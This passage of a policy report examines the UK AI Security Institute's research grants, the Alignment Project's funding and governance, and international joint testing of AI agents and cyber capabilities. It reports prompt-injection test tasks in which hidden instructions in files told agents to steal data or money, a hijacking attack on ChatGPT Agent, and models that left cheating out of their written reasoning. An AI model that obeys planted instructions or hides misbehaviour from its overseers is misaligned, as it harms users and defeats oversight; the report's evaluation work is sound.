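Without a second phase, a team with a good result had to find another funder just as it became useful, and AISI lost much of the benefit of having tried out 20 groups. Other funders have since taken up one of the subjects, the risks of many AI agents interacting. In June 2026 a group including Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA offered up to $10 million for work on it, with grants of up to $1 million each, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind,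 and ARIA*. At least three of AISI's 20 projects had already been on that subject, but AISI left the larger grants to others.

### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. It focused on AISI's research priorities, such as misuse and the protection of safeguards, but other proposals on AI security could also win funding. Applicants had to show that the research wouldn't happen without the money.

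Researchers could apply whenever they were ready until the fund closed in August. A rolling fund avoids months of waiting for the next deadline. But it makes judging harder, because reviewers must decide whether a proposal is good enough without seeing what else will come in. With £5 million to spend, AISI could afford only 25 grants of the maximum size, so funding early applicants generously would have left little for later ones.

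The review had two stages. An applicant first sent a short expression of interest. If AISI liked it, a member of its staff acted as research sponsor and helped the applicant turn it into a full proposal.

A sponsor knows which questions AISI can't answer, what data or computing it might lend, and who in government would read the result, so somebody is more likely to use the research. But sponsors will tend to favour work close to their own, and may find it hard to give up on a proposal they helped write. AISI could reduce this risk by leaving the final decision to staff who didn't help draft the proposal. Sponsorship also takes up the time of the specialists AISI finds hardest to hire. The fund received over a hundred applications in its first three months.

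The first timetable was slow. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reported that applicants would have a decision within 12 weeks, but the terms in the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* allowed AISI 12 weeks for the expression of interest and another 12 for the full proposal. Applicants could therefore wait up to 168 days, plus the time for drafting, compared with the 128 days that applicants to the first programme had waited.

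By June 2025 AISI had shortened its grant process considerably. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives two to four weeks for the first stage, typically two weeks for work with the sponsor, and up to four weeks for the decision. The total of about eight to ten weeks is close to the 71 days AISI had planned for the systemic grants but failed to meet.

The public record doesn't show whether AISI did better this time. The fund's notice on the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025), gives a closing date of 1 August 2025. An application sent that day should have had an answer by about 10 October. The notice still listed no winners when officials last edited it on 27 October, and it gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the work, which looks like a placeholder. This is weak evidence of delay, since departments don't always update such notices. AISI doesn't seem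 to have published a list of awards elsewhere, so the number of grants is also unknown.

| Programme | Promised time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | 48 hours to a decision | 48 hours at first, later up to two weeks |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 71 days from deadline to start of work | 128 days from deadline to published awards |
| Challenge Fund, first terms | Up to 24 weeks, plus drafting | Replaced within months |
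| Challenge Fund, revised terms | About 8 to 10 weeks to a decision | Not published |

### Who can afford to wait for payment

The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to pay Challenge Fund winners at the end of their projects, once it had approved a final report. After applicants complained, it switched to monthly payments in arrears, so researchers spend the money first and AISI pays them back. AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* says the change should ease the strain on smaller organisations in particular.

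Suppose a small nonprofit wins £180,000 for a year's work and spends £15,000 a month, mostly on salaries. Under the first terms, it would have had to cover the full £180,000 itself before receiving any of the grant. Under the revised terms, it sends a report at the end of the first month. If AISI takes another month to check the report and pay, the nonprofit will have spent £30,000 before the first payment arrives. It will stay between £15,000 and £30,000 out of pocket for the rest of the project.

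A university could easily cover £30,000, but for a group of three people that may be all of their reserves or more. Payments also depend on milestone reports, so if an experiment runs late or AISI queries a report, the group may have to cover a third month, bringing the total to £45,000. Some groups will decide not to apply, and AISI won't find out what work they might have done.

Paying afterwards protects taxpayers from a group that takes the money and delivers nothing, but paying one or two months ahead puts only a small part of the grant at risk. If an institute paid the first two months in advance and then checked reports as usual, it would never have more than £30,000 at stake in the example. AISI allows a single advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. It would make more sense as the normal arrangement for small nonprofits without reserves.

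### Buying a finished test

On 5 November 2024, while applications for the systemic grants were still open, AISI also offered a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task.

Unlike a grant, which pays for work whose result nobody knows yet, a bounty rewards a product that the funder can inspect. Bounties suit evaluations fairly well because AISI can run a submitted test on a few models, see whether the task is solvable and check that the scoring works. It doesn't need to judge the author's CV, so an unknown student can beat a famous laboratory.

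A bounty moves the risk from the funder to the entrants. If it pays £15,000 and building a good test takes £5,000 worth of work, an entrant needs a one-in-three chance of winning to break even on average. People with well-paid jobs can take that gamble more easily than people who live from grant to grant. A funder can share the risk by asking for short designs first and paying the most promising entrants to build theirs.

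Bounties also make secrecy difficult, because an outside author always knows the questions. Losing entrants own their tests and may publish or sell them. The organisers therefore need to agree in advance who may keep what, and should probably avoid bounties for tests that contain hazardous biology.

A bounty also can't buy an answer to an open question. AISI could specify a test of whether a model can find a flaw in a web server, but not the Turing Institute's findings on disinformation, because nobody knew beforehand what they would be. There seems to be no public account of how many people entered AISI's bounty or whether AISI now uses any of their tests.

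### Which one to use

| What the institute needs | Suitable instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An early answer about a new model | Fast grant | Reviewers will miss things and favour people they know |
| Ideas and unfamiliar groups in a new field | Open call with a deadline | Slow, and most applicants waste their effort |
| Research on a question its staff already have | Rolling fund with a sponsor | Uses scarce staff time and narrows the choice |
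| A test or tool it can describe and check | Bounty | Entrants carry the risk, and secrets are hard to keep |
| Upkeep of software | Contract of a year or more | Ties up money after needs change |

An open call was a sensible choice for AISI in 2024, because it knew little about systemic safety and wanted ideas from many fields. AISI's mistake was also promising speed, since a call that draws 300 proposals from lawyers, engineers and doctors needs reviewers from all those fields. The Challenge Fund better suited AISI's later, narrower priorities.

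AISI still has no grant for the first row of the table. Suppose a developer releases a model with an unexpected ability, and a university team could test within six weeks whether that ability makes fraud easier. Even on the revised timetable, the Challenge Fund would have taken longer than that to decide. A fast grant for such cases could be as small as £20,000, with a one-page form, two reviewers, a decision within a week and payment in advance. To keep the checks short, AISI could limit these grants to researchers at organisations that had already passed them, including its earlier grant winners. Fifty such grants a year would cost £1 million, less than 2% of AISI's regular budget.

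AISI could publish four dates for each grant: when the application arrived, when AISI decided, when both sides signed and when the first payment went out. The Treasury could then see which step is slow, and a small nonprofit could work out how long its savings have to last.

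## Running a large research fund with outside partners

A £200,000 grant pays a small team for about a year, which is enough to try out an idea but not to expand a field of research. AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, pays up to £1 million per project for work on alignment and control. The fund totals £27 million, equal to about 40% of AISI's budget for 2025/26. Part of the money came from other governments, charities, investors and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests.

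### Who pays

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with nine partners and over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Six more partners joined in February 2026 and the total grew by £12 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

Few of the partners have published how much they contributed. OpenAI gives its figure in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and Davidson (2025) gives Canada's in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic is providing computing resources.

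| Partner | Known contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7.5 million, about £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Up to C$1 million, for Canadian research only |
| Anthropic | Computing, amount not published |
| Microsoft | Not published |
| Other public bodies: Australia's AI Safety Institute, UKRI, ARIA | Not published |
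| Philanthropic funders: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Not published |
| Investors: Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Not published |

OpenAI's money is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the February increase. Some mix of the remaining partners provided the other £6.4 million of that increase. AISI doesn't appear to have published its own share, so outsiders can't work out how much of the fund is public money. The AWS credits seem to be separate from the original £15 million, because Davidson lists them as an addition.

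### Who holds the money and who decides

The partners don't seem to have pooled their money. A winner's university or other host signs a funding agreement with the partner or partners funding it, and partners other than AISI may set their own terms. CIFAR uses Canada's contribution for Canadian projects. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant. Universities and nonprofits receive grants, while a company may receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

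Partners that keep control of their own money are probably easier to recruit, and applicants can use one form to apply to all of them. But two winners of the same competition may work under different rules, including rules on what they can publish.

Seven outside advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both winners of the Turing Award. Others choose the projects, under the procedure described in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI's research sponsors judge the short first applications and then, as in the Challenge Fund, help the shortlisted teams write full proposals. A separate panel assesses those proposals, and a selection board makes the final decision.

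The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* also allows each funder, including the outside partners, to review and score applications by its own criteria.

### The first round

AISI opened applications on the day it announced the fund, whereas applicants for the systemic safety grants had to wait 146 days. The deadline was 10 September 2025. Shortlisted teams had until 15 October to work on a full proposal with their sponsor, and AISI planned to decide between 5 and 19 November.

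The government published the awards on 19 February 2026, 204 days after the launch and 162 days after the deadline. The systemic grants took 316 days from launch but 128 from the deadline, so the Alignment Project was faster overall only because its deadline came sooner after launch. AISI hasn't explained the three months between the planned decisions and the announcement. It may have been waiting for OpenAI and Microsoft to join, or for the AI summit in India where ministers announced the awards. The fund's website dates the grants to 2025, so many winners had probably heard earlier.

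The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%, or about one in 13. That is slightly better than the one in 15 for the systemic grants. The institute funded 59% of the shortlisted applications.

Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged £450,000 if the whole £27 million went out as grants. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that each of the four Canadian projects received C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for its first year. Extending all four for a second year at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than Canada originally offered.

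Winners can also get computing credits and advice from an AISI researcher, typically in monthly calls. The advice may be especially useful because the fund seeks economists and physicists who have never worked on AI safety. AISI also improved on its earlier rules for independent researchers by offering to match them with a host organisation. Other terms remained strict. The fund normally pays in arrears, and the agreement ends if a researcher moves to another university.

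AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the fund in general. It didn't give a reason, but government departments find it hard to carry money from one financial year to the next. Six months is very short for basic research, particularly if the team has to hire someone first. Partners with more flexible budgets can therefore allow projects to run longer, as well as adding money to the fund.

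### Three projects

The winners come from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible on goals of its own, which should reduce its incentive to deceive. Another component tracks the source and reliability of text from the web.

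People can supervise such a system only if the words its components exchange reflect what the components are doing. AISI's study of cheating gives some reason to doubt that they will, because the models it tested often left the cheating out of their written reasoning.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how to design rules and control information so that self-interested people behave well. An auction in which bidders do best by bidding honestly is one example. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues are applying this approach to AI systems, which differ from people in that a developer can decide what they remember. An agent that forgets each conversation can't carry out a plan that depends on the last one, but it is less useful. The team wants to work out such trade-offs systematically. The approach may work less well if AI systems pursue goals less consistently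 than economic models tend to assume.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can reliably predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. This is the easiest of the three projects to judge, because its success depends on whether the method scales up.

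### Why the second round did not open

In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second funding round that summer. The fund's website later dropped the plan. The UK AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grant programmes. The page gives no reason.

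The most plausible explanation for the cancelled round is that AISI lost the people who ran the fund. Geoffrey Irving left for the nonprofit Resolution in June, along with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team. All three are among Resolution's founders, and it says more researchers from that team are joining them. Resolution doesn't connect their departure with the cancellation, so this explanation is an inference. Money may also have been a factor, because AISI's budget fell by 9% in April 2026 and the government's extra £120 million didn't come until October.

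The departures also affect the 60 existing projects. AISI had promised them support from its alignment team, and part of that team left about four months after the awards. Other staff have presumably taken over as sponsors, but a mathematician who was relying on Irving's advice may struggle to get the same help from someone else.

AISI doesn't appear to have announced a successor to the fund. When Resolution launched, it said only that it might explore passing money on to other researchers, so American philanthropic money could fund part of what the second round would have supported. A team that spent the spring preparing a proposal for AISI still lost its best chance of public money, as the winners of the systemic grants did when no second phase followed.

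### Developers' money and AISI's independence

Some people will object to AI developers helping to pay for research on the dangers of their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all contribute, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, as Amazon is in Anthropic. A company that funds such research might steer it towards harmless subjects or discourage researchers from publishing unfavourable findings.

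Two of the fund's advisers have ties to developers as well. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer notes, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Bengio has a different kind of conflict, because his own organisation won a grant. There is no evidence of favouritism in these cases. But AISI doesn't appear to have published the names of the panel or the selection board, so outsiders can't confirm that advisers stayed out of decisions in which they had an interest.

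The fund's rules offer some protection. AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, and research sponsors can't sit on the final panel. Winners own what they produce. But the rules don't define a conflict or specify when someone has to withdraw.

Publication is a more serious gap. Any restrictions depend on the funder and the project, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) advises applicants to clarify the requirements with their funder before they release results. A team funded by a developer might find a basic flaw in that developer's training method and then need its permission to publish. A delay would sometimes be justified, for example to keep criminals from getting a working attack. AISI could guarantee every winner the right to publish after a short security review, with a fixed deadline and no veto for the funder.

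The rules also give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use winners' inventions and to let others use them. It is unclear whether the companies in the coalition are covered by that licence. If so, they could get useful technology cheaply, but that would not be a bad outcome, because alignment research makes models safer only if developers adopt it.

OpenAI replies that its money did not influence selection and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. The timing fits this account, since AISI had planned to finish choosing projects in November and announced OpenAI's contribution in February. If reviewers had ranked the proposals by February, the extra money would have funded the next projects on the list. At the average award, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. The reply would be more convincing if AISI published the date of the ranking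 and the funder of each project. It also covers only OpenAI, and the rules would have let any partner do its own scoring.

There is a good case for taking developers' money. They create the risks and profit from the products, so it seems fair that they pay for some of the research. OpenAI adds that independent teams are better placed to explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Much of the work is also hard to bias, because other mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who paid for it. Bias is a greater concern in experiments on a particular company's models, where researchers have more freedom to choose what to test and how to describe the results.

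The conflict is worse for AISI than for the researchers. AISI has to judge OpenAI's models, and OpenAI pays for about a fifth of AISI's best-known research fund. If AISI publishes a critical report, it could now lose some research money as well as early access to models. Governments could avoid this by having a body that doesn't test models, such as UKRI, collect companies' contributions and run the competition. AISI could still advise on research topics and supply sponsors.

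### Whether one agenda narrows the field

A fund this large can change what researchers choose to study. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project's £27 million is roughly three times that, so academics have a strong incentive to rewrite their proposals to suit its agenda.

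The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out a broad research agenda in *Our priority research areas*, which organises questions by academic discipline and invites proposals on problems it doesn't list. Some subjects get much more detail than others, which AISI attributes to what its team and collaborators have worked on so far. AISI warns readers not to treat the level of detail as a ranking, but applicants may do so anyway because detailed questions are easier to answer.

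The fund's agenda leans towards theory. Two of its advisers, Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise it for seeking "provable guarantees", and a short outside comment, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, calls it "surprisingly theoretical / broad". This probably adds variety to the field. AI companies mostly do experimental work on their current models, and Resolution argues that their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches. Resolution's founders ran the Alignment Project, so they are defending their own research preferences, but a public fund that copied the companies' research would add little to it.

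The selection procedure is more likely than the agenda to narrow the field. AISI allowed only about a week for the first review, in which its sponsors rejected about 700 applications, or 94% of all those that failed. The independent panel and the selection board then rejected 41 more. The main safeguard against AISI's own preferences therefore came after most of the rejections. Applicants rejected in the first review received no individual feedback, so they couldn't tell whether a sponsor had found an error or merely disliked the approach.

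AISI could test this cheaply by giving outside reviewers a random sample of 50 rejected first applications, mixed with some shortlisted ones. If the reviewers wanted to fund many of the rejected ones, AISI would know that its first review was too narrow or too hasty.

### How Canada, the US and ARIA do it

Other public funders have separated research grants from model testing more clearly.

| Programme | Public money | Who runs it | Main subject |
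|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's AI safety programme (Canada) | C$27 million | A research organisation independent of government | Technical and social risks of AI |
| TRAILS (US) | $20 million | A group of universities | Trustworthy AI and public participation |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | The research agency ARIA | Mathematical assurance of AI safety |

When Canada's government set up its own AI safety institute, it gave the research money to CIFAR. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, an average of C$200,000 each, or about a quarter of the Alignment Project's average. At that pace the money would last 11 years, though first years are often slow. CIFAR added the four alignment projects in February 2026 and eight more on social aspects of AI safety in March, described in *CIFAR awards over $1M to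 support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026).

In one of the alignment projects directly relevant to the institutes' testing, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is adapting statistical methods for rare events to language models. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests, evaluators using ordinary testing would need about three million requests without a failure. Better methods could greatly reduce that number, and evaluators could then compare models on failures that are too rare to measure today.

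The University of Maryland leads TRAILS, which began in 2023 with money from the US National Science Foundation and NIST. Its seed grants go to teams from its member universities. This keeps the process simple and helps colleagues start working together, but it can't bring in the unknown outsiders that AISI hoped to find. Through TRAILS, NIST, the parent of the American testing centre, supports outside research even though the centre itself isn't tasked with making grants.

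ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has more than twice the Alignment Project's money and concentrates it on one technical idea, which a programme director develops and assembles teams to pursue. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. A programme like this can pay for parts that only make sense together, which 60 separate grants can't easily do, but if the central idea is wrong, most of the money may be wasted.

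A government with enough money would do well to have both kinds of programme. For a smaller country, Canada's arrangement looks the most practical. CIFAR already knew how to run competitions, and it could join the Alignment Project for a single round while reserving its contribution for Canadian researchers. A Canadian developer that gave money to CIFAR would also not be funding the people who test its models.

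### What the grants have produced

There is very little evidence so far on whether any of this money has made AI safer. AISI has not published an overall account of the Alignment Project's results, and it is too early to expect one. Projects that began around February 2026 and run for 6 to 24 months would finish between August 2026 and February 2028.

Every winner has to send AISI a final report on its findings and their effect, and the fund's staff check whether the project did what it promised. AISI has not clearly committed to publishing these reports. It should publish at least a summary of each, including those on failed projects, because another team could otherwise spend £450,000 repeating an approach that didn't work.

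Canada has reported more, but the account comes from CIFAR itself. Davidson highlights a finished study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models and two projects that were still under way in January 2026: a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, and work on protecting vulnerable users of companion chatbots. CIFAR naturally chose its best examples, and a list of projects can't show what the researchers would have done without the money.

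There appears to be no independent assessment of the Alignment Project, CIFAR's programme, TRAILS' seed grants or Safeguarded AI. AISI's earlier schemes are no better documented. Its 20 systemic grants have produced two substantial reports, and there is no published list of Challenge Fund winners.

The Alignment Project would be fairly easy to evaluate because the 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded are a natural comparison group. In 2028 an outside evaluator could ask experts to judge the work of the funded and unfunded teams without telling them which was which. The fairest comparison would be between teams that scored just above and just below the cut-off, since they should have been about equally promising. If the unfunded teams had found other money and done similar work, AISI's grants would have made little difference. The evaluator would need the panel's scores, so AISI should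 keep them even though many of the people who ran the competition have left.

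## Pooling tests and putting results to use

Even AISI, the best-funded institute, can't test every model in every language and subject. Institutes share some of the work through an international network they set up in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India has an institute but is not a member.

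Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in early December 2025, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. With this narrower purpose, the EU, which regulates AI developers, and the US administration, which resists much foreign regulation, can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on what to do about the result.

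In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance on testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting, which also included companies and civil society groups. Singapore, Canada and France published their own papers on how to test whole AI systems, what evaluators should disclose, and what to test first when money is short.

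NAAIMES's joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), is for evaluators outside the companies that develop the models, including newcomers. It covers automated tests that use existing question sets, but not agents, safeguards, human trials or the interpretation of results. Institutes most need a common method for those last four subjects, and the members plan to take up agents next.

Its most useful advice is about comparing models. Evaluators should always score the answers in the same way, but the choice of prompts depends on what they want to know. They should give two models the same prompt to learn how each responds to the same customer. They may need a different prompt for each model to learn the most it can do, since results from a prompt that suits a model badly are a poor measure of its abilities.

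### Testing agents in nine languages

The network had already tested agents in its third joint exercise, published in July 2025, which involved every member except the US. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking. The aim was to find problems with the testing methods more than to rank models (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

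The institutes took most of the tasks for the fraud and leak tests from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote some new ones. They translated the English originals into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which gave 156 tasks in each language. The agents used simulated tools, so a mistake couldn't transfer real money or leak real data.

Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was innocent but easy to handle badly. For example, a user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password.

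Singapore ran two models as agents on its Moonshot software. Two other models graded the results, and then people who knew each language graded them too.

| Model | Role | Average across languages | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | Agent | Passed 46% of tasks | 33–57% |
| B (smaller, open-weight) | Agent | Passed 23% | 14–35% |
| C (large, closed) | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23% | 15–36% |
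| D (smaller, open-weight) | Judge | Disagreed with people on 28% | 23–41% |

These pass rates measure more than safety. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task, or if it couldn't use its tools in a task that was easy to handle badly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A clumsy but harmless agent could therefore get a low score, and Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate pass rate for each type of task.

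The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. With 156 tasks, each run once, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight points. Translation also introduced errors. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, lowering the agent's score in that language for reasons unrelated to its ability. English did slightly better overall, at about 40%, but only because of Model A.

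### Why the testers disagreed

The human markers sometimes disagreed about whether a task was harmful. For instance, they had to decide whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Two markers could also read the same record and judge the agent's behaviour differently. When a case was unclear, some markers still chose pass or fail, while others marked it as impossible to assess, which removed it from the comparison with the judges.

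The model judges made cruder mistakes. In one task, they classified a user's request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. In others, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked that as a failure because the agent had already done part of the work, but some model judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge recorded an "outright refusal" despite writing that the agent had started the task.

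In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, though in Mandarin Chinese both judges were stricter. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that such judges can't yet reliably replace people in assessing agents. The models in the exercise are now old, so the exact rates are out of date. But people disagreed with each other because the rules were vague, and a better judge wouldn't fix that. To prevent these disagreements, the institutes would have had to agree on what counted as a pass for each doubtful task before marking began.

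### Settings and broken tasks

In the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, E and F, on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. All three began with the same settings and ten attempts per task, then each changed something different. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The US didn't take part, but the testers used its centre's version of Cybench.

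Repeating the attempts mattered because the models' results often varied on the same task. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. Running each task only once would have partly measured luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the other five added little.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it above 0.85 made Model E less successful but hardly affected Model F. (UK AISI's online summary has the models the other way round.) The models probably differed because the testers had set other limits on randomness for Model F but not for Model E. Two institutes could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still have run different tests.

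Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. That finding was soon out of date, because by 2026 UK AISI was testing models that were still making progress at 100 million tokens. The institute had warned that this might happen, and recommended checking the budget's effect on a comparable model before each round of tests.

Some tasks were broken. One prompt told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The agents could often have worked around the fault, so it didn't necessarily cause the failure. But a government that read only the scores might have underestimated both models' capabilities.

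### What two countries added on Kimi K3

The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows how quickly institutes can work together. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, while the company could still have changed that plan.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
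| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Attacks that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench tests models only on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and it gives credit for progress through several stages. Kimi K3 could therefore score 32% without ever reaching the last and most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice. Zero successes in 41 tasks gives a 95% interval of 0–9% for that stage, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is real.

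The cyber range result was less reassuring. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, compared with six and seven for the strongest models. One in ten is a rough estimate (the interval is about 2–40%), but an attacker can run the model again after a failure. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models, so these figures can't be used to compare the models' safeguards.

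UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a scale of overall cyber ability. Each additional 400 points on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance would have a 91% chance with 400 more points. Kimi K3's position is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone. How Moonshot hosted the model before releasing the weights limited what the institutes could run.

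By working together, the two institutes could combine a British cyber range with American data on earlier models. A finding about a Chinese model is also somewhat more credible when it doesn't come from the US alone, though the Chinese government may not regard Britain as neutral. But the assessment gives one set of figures for both institutes, so readers can't tell whether each would have got the same result on its own.

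GLM-5.2 is better for that purpose because both institutes tested it independently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI found that GLM-5.2 got only as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The results are compatible, since AISI also found a smaller gap on short tasks than on long ones. A government that had seen only CAISI's result might have expected Chinese models to catch up on long attacks sooner than AISI's test suggests.

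Involving a second country in testing may also make it harder to withhold results. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security, an online journal on law and security, that the US centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. A foreign partner that helped run the tests could at least have asked why the results hadn't been published.

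### Who uses the results

France's paper for the Seoul meeting advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The decision-makers may work for a developer, a security agency or a standards body.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over a session about half the time and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day. A model's safeguards are often harder to repair, because blocking one harmful request may leave many similar ones that still work.

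For the security agencies, the best example is the advice on AI incidents that the NSA and CISA issued with the US centre in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the advice draws partly on what the centre learned from secure tests of leading models and their safeguards. The agencies also used older guidance on cyberattacks and comments from a NIST consortium. Outsiders can't trace a particular practice in the advice to a particular test.

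Standards work is easier to trace. In early 2026 the US centre published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, numbered NIST AI 800-2, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. By July the international network had based its own guidance on that draft. It adopted the American principles for designing a test, which evaluators in countries such as Kenya and South Korea may now follow, and added more detail on how to bring out a model's full ability.

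All this guidance is voluntary, but some of the same ideas have more force in Europe. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold under real conditions. Developers that want to meet the code therefore have a reason to read the institutes' advice.

### Two proposals from autumn 2026

AISI has begun to advise developers on more than testing. On 12 October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks leading AI companies most urgently need and how it will develop them with industry. AISI is well placed to do this because it sees the work of several competing companies, while each company mainly knows its own. But it will later have to judge whether practices it helped write work, and it may be slow to admit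 that one doesn't.

The American proposal covers a subject missing from the network's guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the US centre had published its draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much a model helps people, as SP 2400-801 on 24 November.

Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help and 20 succeed. Of another 100 who use an internet search instead, 10 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is also about 10 points, so the true uplift could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20 points. A newspaper could also correctly report the result as a doubling, which sounds more dramatic.

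The comparison group matters just as much. Comparing a new model's users with volunteers who have no AI measures the total effect of using the model, while comparing them with volunteers who have last year's model measures how much danger the new one adds. A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about the added danger, and a health ministry preparing for an attack may care more about the total effect. Guidance requiring evaluators to state which comparison they used would prevent a good deal of confusion.

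### Testing without the power to stop a release

Critics of voluntary testing say it lends a model the government's approval without giving the government any control. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* points out that AISI neither approves nor bans models. A customer who reads that a government institute tested a model may still assume the model passed, although such tests usually have no pass or fail result. AISI agreed with OpenAI that GPT-6.2 Astra belonged in the company's highest category of cyber risk, and OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards.

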